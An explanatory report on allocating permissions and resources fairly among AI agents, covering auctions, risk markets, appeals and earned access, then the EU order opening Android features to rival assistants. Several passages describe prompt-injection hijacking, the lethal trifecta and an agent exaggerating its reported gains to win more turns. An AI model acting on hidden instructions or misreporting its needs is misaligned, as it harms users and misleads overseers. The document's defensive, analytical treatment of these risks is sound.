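The company also has to choose the time limit. A short limit may interrupt an edit halfway, while a long one makes others wait if the agent holding the lock crashes. The company can often avoid this problem by letting agents prepare drafts separately and take the lock only to publish. An agent shouldn't hold the lock while it waits for a person's approval, because it would be idle while others need access. If agents can renew their locks, the company should limit renewals, or one agent could hold the lock all day.

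*A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) describes a central arbitrator that, unlike a queue, takes account of which agents lost out earlier. Each agent reports how much it expects to gain from an action, and the arbitrator adjusts these estimates to favour agents that have received less so far. The method did well in simulations of ride-sharing, homelessness prevention and job allocation, but the researchers did not test it on language-model agents. It also assumes that the reported gains are accurate, so an agent that exaggerated could get more turns than it should.

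### Auctions with equal budgets

In an auction, teams show how much they value access by how much they bid for it. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency, which users' agents then use to bid for shared resources such as computing power, private datasets, specialised tools or priority in a queue. The owner can require extra approval for high bids and periodically issues new currency so that agents can respond to changing needs.

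The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who proposed an "envy test" for the result. The auction passes if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. Differences in what people receive should then reflect what they wanted rather than how much they had to spend.

With only one resource, equal budgets give the same allocation as max-min filling. If each team has 100 tokens to spend on record queries, the price settles at a quarter of a token per query. East spends all its tokens on 400 queries, while West and Refunds each buy the 300 they need and have 25 tokens left. An auction is more useful when there are several resources and the company doesn't know which ones each team values most.

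Teams with equal budgets can have unequal needs. East has three times as many customers as West, so its budget buys 4.4 queries per customer, while West can buy the 10 it needs. The company could give larger budgets to teams with greater needs, but it would then have to judge those needs, which the auction was supposed to avoid. If it accepted each team's estimate, the result would be the proportional cuts again, and teams would have the same reason to exaggerate.

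Teams can also manipulate a competitive market, which Ghodsi and colleagues compare with DRF. In this market, every team starts with an equal share of each resource. With West idle, East would handle 78 cases and Refunds would pay 44 refunds. But if Refunds pretended to need 10 queries per refund, its extra demand would make queries more expensive and approvals cheaper. Refunds would then pay 50 refunds, and East would handle only 50 cases. Under DRF, Refunds would pay 8 fewer refunds if it told the same lie.

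Tomašev and colleagues themselves warn that more capable agents may bid more cleverly, so equal budgets wouldn't remove their advantage. This is plausible, since people represented by a stronger model got better prices in Anthropic's market experiment. They also object that the auction would leave out anyone who has no agent or doesn't want to take part. Their case for such markets rests on theory rather than on trials with agents.

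### Trading allowances of risk

A company can also divide up the total risk it is willing to take. Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi (2007), in *Trading in Risk*, proposed this for employees who need access to sensitive information. When an employee asks for a document, the system estimates the risk and quotes a price in risk tokens. The employee can pay, ask for a safer form of access, or buy more tokens from colleagues using an internal currency. The company issues only as many tokens as its risk tolerance allows, and each token can be used only once.

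The market lets a team get unusual access for a good reason without waiting for somebody to rewrite the rules, while still capping total estimated risk. In the researchers' simulations, it achieved more benefit for a given amount of risk than allocation by managers. The researchers assumed that employees act rationally and that the company can estimate benefits and risks reasonably well. *MarketNet*, another older proposal, uses prices and budgets to limit the damage an attacker can do. An attacker who took over an agent could spend only that agent's budget.

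Molloy and colleagues acknowledge that employees might hoard tokens so that others can't work, collude, or buy access with money from a foreign spy agency. They suggest using incentives and trading records to deter and detect such abuse. The ceiling applies only to the estimated risk, so if the company prices a dangerous permission too low, it can stay within its token limit and still suffer far more harm than it planned for.

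A market may also concentrate dangerous permissions in one agent. In the invented company, the three permissions that make up the lethal trifecta have a combined risk weight of 8 and cost 8 tokens whether three agents buy one each or one agent buys all three. The team that values access most will often want all three, because together they let an agent handle a case from start to finish.

Molloy and colleagues' system can refuse a request by setting an infinite price. The company could use this to block forbidden combinations regardless of a team's budget, as elastic least privilege does. The company would also need to recheck the links between agents after each trade.

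## Deciding requests, appeals and reviews

Some of the company's first grants will soon be wrong, even if it makes them carefully. Tasks change, some agents turn out to need permissions that nobody foresaw, and others keep permissions they no longer use. The company needs a procedure for changing grants, and that procedure can also be unfair, for example if the company reviews one team's requests more carefully than another's. Official and industry guidance deals mainly with granting and revoking access, so the advice below on appeals, trials and earned access is mostly based on reasoning rather than tested methods.

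### Who asks, who decides and what they record

An agent is often the first to discover that it lacks a permission, but its request is weak evidence of a need, because a hidden instruction may have prompted the request. The agent can flag the problem, but a named person on its team should make the request.

Software can approve a request at once if the permission is low-risk, falls within the role ceiling and creates no forbidden combination. People should decide the rest. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, security chief at the software company Immuta, points out that a security team can assess risk but may not know whether a dataset suits a business task. The people responsible for the data often do, so both should help decide. Neither reviewer should belong to a team that wants the same access.

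People's approval means little if they have to decide too often. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) discusses this problem in *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), an August 2026 text on agent identity. According to *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊*, a summary on the Japanese technology site @IT, NIST warns that users who get constant requests may start approving them by reflex, as happens with repeated login prompts. One alternative it describes is a "flight plan", in which a person approves a range of actions in advance and the agent has to stay within it.

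NIST also objects to agents that borrow a user's credentials, because it is then hard to tell who acted. Scott makes a related point about logs. An entry showing that a service account opened sensitive data doesn't tell an investigator who authorised that or why. For each decision, the company should therefore record:

- the task, the permission and any limits on it
- who asked and who decided
- which narrower permissions they considered
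- which model the agent was running
- when the grant ends
- for a refusal, whether the reason was lack of need, risk, limited capacity or a conflict of interest, and what would change the answer.

NIST followed this in October with ten principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they require each agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and a tamper-evident record of its actions that the agent cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten.

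### Appealing against a refusal

People care about being heard as well as about the result. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) recounts a case from the psychologists Lind and Tyler in which a court dismissed a woman's traffic ticket, but she left angry because the judge had never listened to her evidence.

Suppose West's team asks for permission to email couriers without approval, and the company refuses because of the risk. The team should be able to appeal to someone who didn't make the first decision. It might argue that the company got a fact wrong, that a narrower permission would be safe, or that East has the same permission for the same work. Teams can only make the last argument if they can see what permissions comparable agents have and why.

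An appeal needs a deadline, since a slow appeal has the same effect as a refusal. While it is pending, the company can offer a safer substitute, such as priority in the approval queue. If the appeal succeeds because the rule was wrong, the company should reopen similar refusals. Otherwise, access will go to the teams with the time and confidence to complain. West's customers can't appeal at all, so the person deciding the appeal should ask how the refusal affects them.

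### When grants end

Agents tend to keep access they no longer need unless somebody revokes it. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access* describes how this happens. To show that an agent is useful, a team connects it through an existing account or key. The pilot goes into production with the original key still active. The agent then gets broader permissions for new tasks, and it becomes harder to tell who is responsible for it.

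Suppose West began as a pilot on the support manager's account, which can also issue refunds and edit product documents. West would then have a risk weight of 14, compared with East's 9, although nobody decided that West should have more.

The article's author co-founded JumpCloud, which sells software for managing such access. The company surveyed 800 IT leaders in Britain and the United States and found that non-human identities outnumbered employees in 83% of organisations, while only 21% had controls to govern them. The share requiring human review before high-risk AI actions had fallen from 40% to 25% in six months. JumpCloud has a commercial interest in these findings, and non-human identities include ordinary software accounts as well as agents.

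Scott thinks agents accumulate access differently from employees, who usually gain it gradually as they change roles. An agent may work for several people with different permissions and start other agents to help. If it kept the access each person lent it, it could end up with more than any of them has.

Every agent should have a named owner, and its access should have an end date. The owner is responsible for the agent's purpose and decides whether to ask for renewal. With an end date, access stops unless someone decides to renew it, rather than continuing until someone decides to remove it. A permission for a single task can end with the task. Longer grants need a review date, which should come sooner for riskier permissions. Reviewers should check whether the purpose still exists as well as whether the agent has used the permission, since an agent may need a permission it rarely uses.

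Automatic expiry can also be unfair. A small, busy team is more likely to miss a renewal date, and its customers would suffer as a result. The company can reduce this risk with reminders and a short grace period for low-risk permissions.

Some events should trigger a review before the end date:

| Event | First response |
|---|---|
| Misuse or signs of an attack | Suspend the permission, then investigate |
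| The pilot or task ends | Let the permission lapse |
| The owner leaves | Find a new owner by a set date or suspend the agent |
| A change to another agent creates a dangerous combination | Review both agents |
| The underlying model changes | Retest before the new model goes live |

ITPro advises companies to test in advance that they can suspend an agent and revoke its access. After a suspension, the agent's team should get a prompt hearing, particularly if a change to someone else's agent was the cause.

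### Access earned by a good record

A company can supervise an agent closely at first, then less closely as evidence builds up. West might first need approval for every email, then have a person check one in ten, and finally send emails freely within fixed limits. This lets teams gain access through good work rather than persuasive requests.

The company should measure the record by the number of uses. A rule that required one month without misuse would demand three times as much evidence from East as from West, because East handles three times as many cases. The record should also concern the permission in question. An agent that has read customer records safely for a year has shown little about how it would issue refunds.

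An agent can't show that it would use a permission well until it has the permission, but the company won't grant the permission without that evidence. If agent East already has the permission, its record will keep improving while agent West's stays empty, even if West would do just as well.

A trial can test West's replies before it is allowed to send them unchecked. West could first draft replies to closed tickets, which puts no customer at risk. It could then draft replies to live tickets for a person to check before sending. The company should include some planted attacks in the trial, since a real attacker may wait until it is over.

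The more harm a mistake could do, the more cases the trial needs. Letting West send email without approval is worth about €2 a case. If West can write only to the customer on the ticket, and bad advice costs €200, the permission breaks even at one such mistake in 100 cases. About 300 cases without a mistake would give 95% confidence that the rate is lower, and West handles that many in ten hours. Unrestricted email would need the 15,000 cases calculated earlier, which would take West 500 hours, so a short trial can't support that permission.

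Trials also use up human attention. Checking all of West's drafts would take 30 of the company's 60 approvals an hour, so the company would need to run the trial during a quiet period. It should offer every agent that does the same work a trial on the same terms.

An agent's good record applies only to the combination of model, instructions and tools it was using at the time. If West's team replaces the model, West may behave quite differently, since models vary widely in how readily they choose needlessly powerful tools. The company should rerun the trial tasks on the new model before switching. If the results are good, West could keep its low-risk permissions and return to spot checks for the others until it has a new record. Testing before the switch also protects West's customers from losing service because of an upgrade they didn't choose.

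### Giving claimants an equal say

Some decisions, such as when approvers work or which rule governs a queue, affect every team at once. For these, Caiata and colleagues propose a standard they call procedural fairness, which gives claimants equal influence over a decision instead of equal benefits from it.

They derived it for multi-agent bandits, a simplified model in which a decision-maker repeatedly chooses one of several options without knowing their average rewards at first. Each choice gives every participant a reward, though the amounts may differ. Each of the *N* participants controls 1/*N* of the probability of choosing an option, and all of that share must go to the option or options the participant likes best.

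Suppose the company reviews Research's edits once a day. The teams that run East and West want the review in the morning, and Research's team wants it in the afternoon. Each team gains 1 from its preferred time and 0 from the other. Giving each team an equal say puts the review in the morning on two days in three. Minimising inequality splits the days evenly between morning and afternoon, and maximising the total benefit puts every review in the morning.

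The paper also measures how close a policy comes to an equal say. With an even split between mornings and afternoons, mornings have a probability of 1/2. East's team can claim its full third from that half, which leaves only a sixth for West's team. Research's team gets its full third from the afternoons. The score is 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 5/6.

Caiata and colleagues prove that no policy can always combine an equal say with the most equal outcomes, or with the greatest total gain. In a version of their counterexample, one team gains 0.5 from option A and nothing from option B, while two other teams each gain 1 from B and nothing from A.

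| Standard | Probability of A | First team's average gain | Each other team's average gain | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal say | 1/3 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| Equal outcomes | 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Greatest total | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The proofs show that some decisions involve such conflicts, but they don't show that all decisions do. In 7,776 simulated cases, policies that gave an equal say achieved 97% of the greatest possible total on average. Policies that maximised the total scored 0.78 for equal say, and those that minimised inequality scored 0.67. The equal-say policies also scored 0.98 out of 1 for equality of outcomes, only slightly above the 0.97 scored by policies that maximised the total and ignored inequality.

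Giving two participants an equal say can greatly hurt one of them when the other barely cares about the choice. In another of the paper's examples, the first participant values the two options at 1 and 0.99, and the second values them at 0 and 1. Always choosing the second option gives them 0.99 and 1. An equal say requires choosing each option half the time, which raises the first participant's average to 0.995 and cuts the second's to 0.5. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses because they think getting a good second choice doesn't make up for lacking influence. Their position is easier to defend for people with a stake in a public decision than for teams scheduling a document review, most of which would probably prefer to compromise.

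The company should rule out unsafe options before it gives anyone a say, and it should divide influence among teams instead of agents. The standard doesn't determine whether a particular agent should receive a permission, since the model covers choices that affect everyone.

### Letting a language model decide

A language model could read requests in plain language and decide them quickly, but two studies suggest that its decisions would often not seem fair to people.

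In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) gave four models ten problems from an earlier study of people. Each problem involved dividing a few items, and sometimes money, among people who valued them differently. They asked each model for the fairest division 100 times per problem. In one problem, only one division gave everyone exactly equal value. People chose it most often, at 32.6%, but GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts and the other three models never did.

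The difference was clearer when a problem included money. Three people could receive items worth 45, 40 and 45 to them, with 5 units of money left over. Giving the money to the second person made all three equal. Among people, 55.1% gave this answer, compared with 8% of GPT-4o's responses and 2% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 never gave it.

Some errors were simple mistakes. In one case, GPT-4o had given three people items they valued at 47, 48 and 20 in total, and had one item left. It said it would give the last item to the person with the lower total, then gave it to the person with 47. The final values were 52, 48 and 20. Giving the item to the third person would have raised the lowest value to 43.

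GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually picked the equal division when they chose from a list of possible divisions instead of devising their own. Changing the order in which the prompt listed the people or items could also change the answer, which is a serious flaw in an allocator.

These models are now old, but newer ones still differ from people. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 150 people who had judged divisions of ten items among four pirates. Each model answered the same 1,500 questions as the people, from the position of one pirate. Some questions were about whether the pirate's share was acceptable, and others about whether the pirate would like to swap. The main models matched the individual answers 55% to 67% of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent, matched 61%, less than the much smaller Phi-4. People also disagreed with one another, so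 no model could have matched them all.

The models were stricter than people. They usually accepted envy-free shares but were less willing to accept shares that met only weaker standards such as EF1. They also responded differently from people when they could see the other pirates' shares. This information raised the proportion of people who accepted their own share from 80% to 86%, but lowered GPT-5.6-Terra's acceptance rate from 33% to 19%.

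This study tested models as recipients, not as allocators, and its test problems left out need and merit, which matter a lot for permissions. Agreement with people also isn't proof of fairness. But the two studies give an owner good reason not to let a model choose the standard. People should choose it, and ordinary software can then do the arithmetic, as it can for max-min filling. A model could still help by summarising requests or pointing out missing information. If the company lets a model recommend decisions, it should swap the teams' names and the order of their requests to check that the recommendations stay the same.

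### Auditing the refusals

Suppose the company reviews a month of decisions and finds that East and West each had 45 wrongful refusals, meaning refusals of permissions they needed and could safely have had. West fared worse despite the equal counts, because it made 300 requests and East made 900. West's wrongful refusal rate was therefore 15%, compared with 5% for East. A combined rate of 7.5% would not show this difference.

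Before calling this unfair, the company should check several things:

1. **Chance.** If the requests were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would be roughly 6 to 14 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.
2. **Repeated failures.** One fault may have caused many refusals. If a broken credential blocked 30 of West's requests in one afternoon, removing them would leave 15 refusals in 270 requests, or 5.6%. Agents may also retry the same request several times.
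3. **How the company found the errors.** If it reviewed only refusals that teams appealed against, a team that appealed more would appear to suffer more errors. Reviewers should examine a random sample from both agents without knowing which agent made each request.
4. **Unnecessary requests.** The rate should count only requests that deserved approval. If that was true of 800 of East's requests and 150 of West's, the rates would be 5.6% and 30%.
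5. **The mix of requests.** West may ask for sensitive permissions more often.
6. **Consequences.** A refusal that delays a reply by a minute matters less than one that leaves a customer without help.
7. **Wrongful approvals.** A stricter check may refuse more legitimate requests but also stop more dangerous ones.

The mix of requests could explain the whole gap:

| | East's requests | East's wrongful refusals | West's requests | West's wrongful refusals |
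|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 675 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Sensitive | 225 | 45 (20%) | 225 | 45 (20%) |
| **All** | **900** | **45 (5%)** | **300** | **45 (15%)** |

In this case, the company treats the two agents alike when they request the same kind of permission. West's team could still object that its work requires sensitive permissions more often, so the errors affect its customers more. An error rate of 20% is also a problem for both teams.

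The company should find out why it refuses so many legitimate sensitive requests. If the permission is too broad, a narrower version would let the company approve more requests from both agents. Wrongly refusing another 90 of East's requests would equalise the overall rates, but it would help nobody.

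## Equal access for rival assistants on one platform

A platform owner has a conflict of interest when its own assistant competes with the assistants that ask it for access. Each refusal protects its own product, and the owner can often point to a real security risk that outsiders find hard to assess. In one such case, on 16 July 2026, the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, ordered Google to give rival AI assistants access to Android features that is as effective as the access Google's own services have, including its assistant, Gemini.

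### The duty behind the decision

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) places extra duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach consumers. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free and effective interoperability with the hardware and software features that its operating system controls. Google has had to do this for Android since March 2024.

According to the European Commission's press release on the decision, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), rival assistants have only restricted access to key Android functions, while Google's services have full access. The Commission's longer explanation, *Alphabet specification proceedings*, adds that around 60% of European mobile users have Android devices. On those devices, Gemini has almost exclusive use of functions such as voice activation and taking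 actions in other apps.

The Commission opened proceedings in January 2026 and published draft measures in April. The final decision specifies how Google must meet an existing duty. It is legally binding but does not find that Google broke the law and imposes no fine. If Google fails to comply, the penalty can reach 10% of its annual global revenue, or 20% for repeated infringements, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing*.

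### The eleven features

The decision covers eleven features, including waking an assistant and running it in the background. Google may require certification for five of them and must leave the other six open.

| Stage | Feature | What it lets an assistant do | Certification allowed? |
|---|---|---|:---:|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button or navigation handle | Open when the user presses the button | No |
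| Invocation | Always-on wake word | Respond to a spoken phrase, even with the screen off | No |
| Context | Central access to app data on the device | Search data from many apps in one place | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Use the screen, location and other signals to suggest actions unprompted | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
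| Actions | Structured on-device integration | Carry out tasks that apps offer, such as sending a message | Yes |
| Actions | Screen automation | Operate an app in a separate virtual window by imitating the user | Yes |
| Actions | System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Resources | System-level on-device models | Use models already on the phone, including Gemini Nano | No |
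| Resources | On-device model implementation | Install and run its provider's own models on the phone | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Google must provide all of this free of charge, including on Android devices from other manufacturers. It must also supply documentation, let developers test the features and give them technical help. The duty covers only what a device can already do, so it does not require adding a wake-word chip to a phone that lacks one.

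The measures are detailed enough to cover wake words. Detection has two stages, according to *A big win for Android interoperability*, a response from Open Home Foundation, which develops smart-home software. A low-power chip listens for a possible match, and the assistant's own software then checks it. Developers can supply their own wake word without a commercial agreement with Google. Several assistants must also be able to listen at once, so that a user could call one to control the lights and another to write an email.

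Users decide which assistants to install and which features each may use. An assistant can read an app's stored data or carry out structured tasks in it only if the app's developer has made them available. Google must do this for eight of its own apps: Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone. For screen automation, the Commission mentions only the user's consent. An assistant may therefore be able to operate a food-delivery company's app even if the company offers no structured tasks.

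The deadlines are as follows.

| Latest date | What Google must do |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Publish draft certification terms for comment |
| 1 May 2027 | Publish the final terms and start accepting applications |
| 1 August 2027 | Provide the features in Android 18 |
| 1 August 2028 | Let several assistants listen for wake words at once, in Android 19 |

### Who certifies a rival, and who can withdraw its access

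For the five restricted features, Google may set objective and non-discriminatory conditions on privacy, security and integrity, but it may not add commercial conditions. Google or an independent certifier has four weeks to assess each application.

The conditions are less precise than this suggests. According to *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a Wolters Kluwer legal commentary that cites the measures paragraph by paragraph, a provider may have to show that its assistant can reason well enough to act on a user's intent, that it has "adequately hardened" the assistant against the main risks of agents, and that it keeps up with newly discovered vulnerabilities. None of these requirements includes a number that an outsider could check.

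According to the same commentary, Google approves the independent certifiers and can revoke any certification. It can also temporarily suspend an assistant's access to the restricted features if it has a consistent body of evidence that the assistant's practices could cause serious and immediate harm to users. A provider can appeal, but Google appoints the body that hears the appeal. Google also writes the conditions that assistants must meet, and it competes with their providers.

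A provider that applies on 1 May 2027 should have an answer by 29 May, which leaves about nine weeks to fix a problem or win an appeal before the August deadline. A wrongful refusal could leave the provider without its most useful features when Android 18 brings them to competitors. Wolters Kluwer points out that the five restricted features are roughly the ones that matter most to a rival, since they let an assistant understand the user's situation and act on it.

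The Commission was stricter with Apple. In a March 2025 decision about connecting other companies' devices to iPhones, it held that a gatekeeper can't be left to decide which companies benefit from Article 6(7). It also rejected the argument that outsiders are untrustworthy merely because they are not the gatekeeper. According to a Wolters Kluwer commentary, that reasoning contradicts the certification of Android assistants. The commentary also explains the difference more sympathetically, suggesting that the Commission regards agents as riskier than headphones or watches. That explanation is reasonable, because a compromised assistant can read messages and place orders, but it supports certification more than it supports Google's degree of control over it.

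### Equally effective access

The legal standard is non-discrimination between the platform owner's agent and its rivals. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank that supported the April draft, describes this as access on terms equivalent to those of Google's own services. The final decision requires equally effective solutions, which is not the same as giving every assistant identical technical permissions.

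Google can give rivals access through a different technical route from its own if that route works as well. The April draft would have let outside apps use the same privileged programming interfaces, or equivalent ones, as AICore, the Android component that runs Google's on-device models. The final measures instead require access to the same functions, except those available only to internal parts of the operating system. This lets Google redesign Android without asking the Commission to amend the decision. It also makes compliance harder to check, as Wolters Kluwer objects, because a developer can test a documented interface directly but has to infer from how the assistants behave whether access is equally effective.

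Giving a rival the same permissions as Gemini could also fall short of the standard. Suppose a rival can listen for its wake word only after the user changes settings in four different menus, while Gemini listens from the start. Both assistants have the permission, but far fewer people will use the rival's wake word. The Commission rules out unnecessarily cumbersome settings and extra friction for the user. Google also can't require an assistant to hold a default role, such as being the phone's chosen assistant, to get access.

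If Google adds a function to any of the eleven features, it must offer that function to other providers when its own services get it. Rivals' permissions therefore expand along with Gemini's, so a fixed list would soon be out of date.

Assistants with equal access may still perform differently because one has a better model. In a hypothetical test, suppose Gemini completes 90 of 100 tasks and a rival completes 75. If Gemini completed only 78 when using the rival's route into Android, worse access would account for 12 tasks of the 15-task gap and a weaker model for the other 3. The Commission would need Google's help to run that test with Gemini, but it could test a third model through both routes instead.

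The standard is also open to the levelling-down objection. Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), a commentary on a technology blog, raises the possibility that Google will remove the built-in Gemini from Android in the EU, or reduce it to the privileges of an ordinary app. Rivals would then be equal to Gemini without gaining any access. The commentary also predicts that new features will reach the EU late or never, because Google would first have to make them work for other assistants. These are predictions, and either course would weaken Google's own product for many users. But a rule that only compares rivals' access with the owner's can't prevent this outcome. Preventing it would require guaranteeing rivals a minimum level of access, whatever Gemini has.

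### The security objections and the Commission's answers

Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, set out Google's case against the final measures. They run security and privacy work on Android, and twelve outside specialists signed their article, several of them from companies that test or certify products. They welcome certification for some features but object that:

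- any app must be able to get ambient data, including continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen
- users must have a way to bypass certification, so a scammer could talk a victim into giving an unvetted app control of the screen
- an outside certifier could admit an app to restricted features without oversight by Google or the phone's manufacturer
- hidden instructions in a web page or message could hijack even an honest assistant.

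The article also cites many figures on fraud, including a survey in which 44% of people said they encountered a mobile scam every day. These figures show that phones attract criminals, but they don't measure how much worse fraud would become if more assistants had Gemini's access.

Apple (2026) objected to the April draft, which had no certification process. It argued that the draft relied almost entirely on consent, although few users can follow what several apps might do with continuous access to their screen, microphone and messages. It also argued that some features would strain the device, because several assistants listening at once compete for the same processor and battery, and that rivals would get free use of models that cost billions of dollars to develop. Apple has a stake in the outcome because the DMA applies to it too. It accepted that the Android measures have no legal effect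 on its products, but said that imposing them on iPhones and iPads would be incompatible with its approach to product design.

The European Commission replies that Google may take strictly necessary and proportionate steps to protect the integrity of its system. EU law on data protection and on the security of digital products continues to apply, and users can choose assistants with better privacy. On ambient data, the Commission says rivals get access under the same conditions of user consent and awareness as Google.

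That answer weakens part of Google's complaint. Kleidermacher and Liderman warn of "hidden background access", but rivals are entitled to hidden access only if Google's own services have it. Google's *Android's Agentic Future* describes a notification that the user can't dismiss and that stays at the top of the screen while Gemini works. It also promises a record of which assistants were active in the past 24 hours and which apps they used. Google could apply such safeguards to every assistant without refusing any access.

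The two accounts of the measures differ on outside certifiers. Kleidermacher and Liderman want Google to keep the final say over approval, suspension and revocation. Wolters Kluwer reads the measures as already letting Google choose the certifiers and suspend or revoke access. On that reading, Google lacks only a veto over each approval by an outside certifier, and giving it one would make this route much less independent of Google.

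Apple proposed a different design, in which a trusted operating-system agent would handle assistants' requests to use the phone. A rival would ask this agent to send a message or find a document, and the agent would check the request against what the user wanted. The rival would never access the data or the other app directly. This would limit the damage from a hijacked assistant, but the platform owner's agent would see rivals' requests and decide which to carry out. The arrangement would be fair only if Gemini had to use the same agent and follow the same rules.

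### Whether certification covers the right features

Certification suits actions well. All three features that let an assistant act on apps or settings are on the restricted list, and a wrong payment or a deleted file may be impossible to undo. A provider that must prove its competence before its assistant operates other apps has less reason to complain than one that Google shuts out altogether.

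The division is less convincing for information. Google may require certification for context-aware intelligence, which can include the contents of the screen, but not for ambient data, which also includes them. An app that failed certification could therefore still see much of the same information if the user agreed. OpenCode's Plan mode has the same weakness.

The open features may also be enough for the lethal trifecta. An assistant that watches the screen sees both private messages and text written by strangers, and almost any assistant has an internet connection, so it could send private data to an attacker without using a restricted feature. Android apps can already ask to use the microphone and camera, so some of this risk exists today, but continuous access would increase it.

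Moving all ambient data to the restricted list would close this gap, but it would also let Google delay a simple translation app that needs the microphone for two minutes. Requiring certification only for continuous background access, and leaving open any access that the user starts and can see, would do less harm to rivals. Because the adopted measures keep ambient data open, the Commission would probably have to amend them first.

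Certification also does little to prevent hijacking. A reputable provider can pass every check and still have an assistant that follows instructions on a malicious web page. Gemini has the same weakness. The danger is therefore a poor reason to give only one company access, though it supports limiting what any assistant, including Google's own, can do without confirmation.

The bypass is harder to judge because the Commission's explanation doesn't describe how an uncertified assistant would get access. It says only that users can always consent to any feature for an assistant they install, which is consistent with Google's claim. If a single tap is enough, certification does little more than warn users. If Google may make the process slow and explicit for uncertified apps, the bypass preserves users' freedom to choose while making scams harder. But Google could also use slow, frightening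 warnings to steer people back to Gemini, so the Commission would have to examine the wording of these warnings as well as the code.

Much therefore depends on supervision. The Commission plans to monitor Google closely for two years, and Google will report regularly on its progress. Under the April draft, Google would have prepared public versions of all five types of report as they fell due. The final measures require this only for the report on each finished feature. Google must prepare public versions of the others only if the Commission asks. Rivals know best where their access falls short of Gemini's, but they will see less of the evidence while Google can still change the design.

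### Other rules for rival access

On the same day, the Commission issued a second decision that requires Google to share search data with competing search engines, including AI chatbots that offer search. The terms differ from those for Android. Google can charge for the data under a set formula, must anonymise it, and may assess whether sharing it with a particular company would pose serious security or privacy risks. Checking each recipient in advance may be justified because Google can switch off access to a phone feature but can't take back data that a company has copied.

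Ordinary competition law offers a slower route. The law firm Macfarlanes reports in *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) that the Commission is still investigating whether Meta abused a dominant position by restricting rival chatbots' access to WhatsApp. The Italian competition authority was the first to investigate. In such a case, the authority has to prove both dominance and abuse, while Article 6(7) imposes the duty on a gatekeeper in advance. Bruegel supported the Android measures partly because they could avoid a long antitrust case that would probably achieve little.

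Britain's competition authority has proposed a rule under which Android and Chrome users would regularly see a screen for choosing a search engine, with qualifying AI assistants among the options. This would help rival assistants find users but would not let them do anything more on those users' phones.

### The court challenge

Google has asked the EU's General Court to annul both July decisions. The policy database Digital Policy Alert records the Android case as T-639/26, brought on 28 September 2026. Google has argued publicly that the Android decision weakens vital security protections. Macfarlanes expects Google to add that deep access for outsiders would make phones less reliable and discourage innovation.

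Bringing a case does not suspend the decision. Google also asked for a temporary suspension, but a spokesperson quoted in CNA's *Google asks EU court to suspend order to open up* tied that request to the search data. The Android deadlines therefore still apply, and Google must publish draft certification terms by February 2027 whether or not the court has ruled. Macfarlanes knows of only one earlier ruling on suspending a DMA requirement, in which the court refused to grant a suspension to TikTok's owner, ByteDance. If Google wins on security or proportionality, other gatekeepers will have more room to resist detailed orders about whose agents they must admit.
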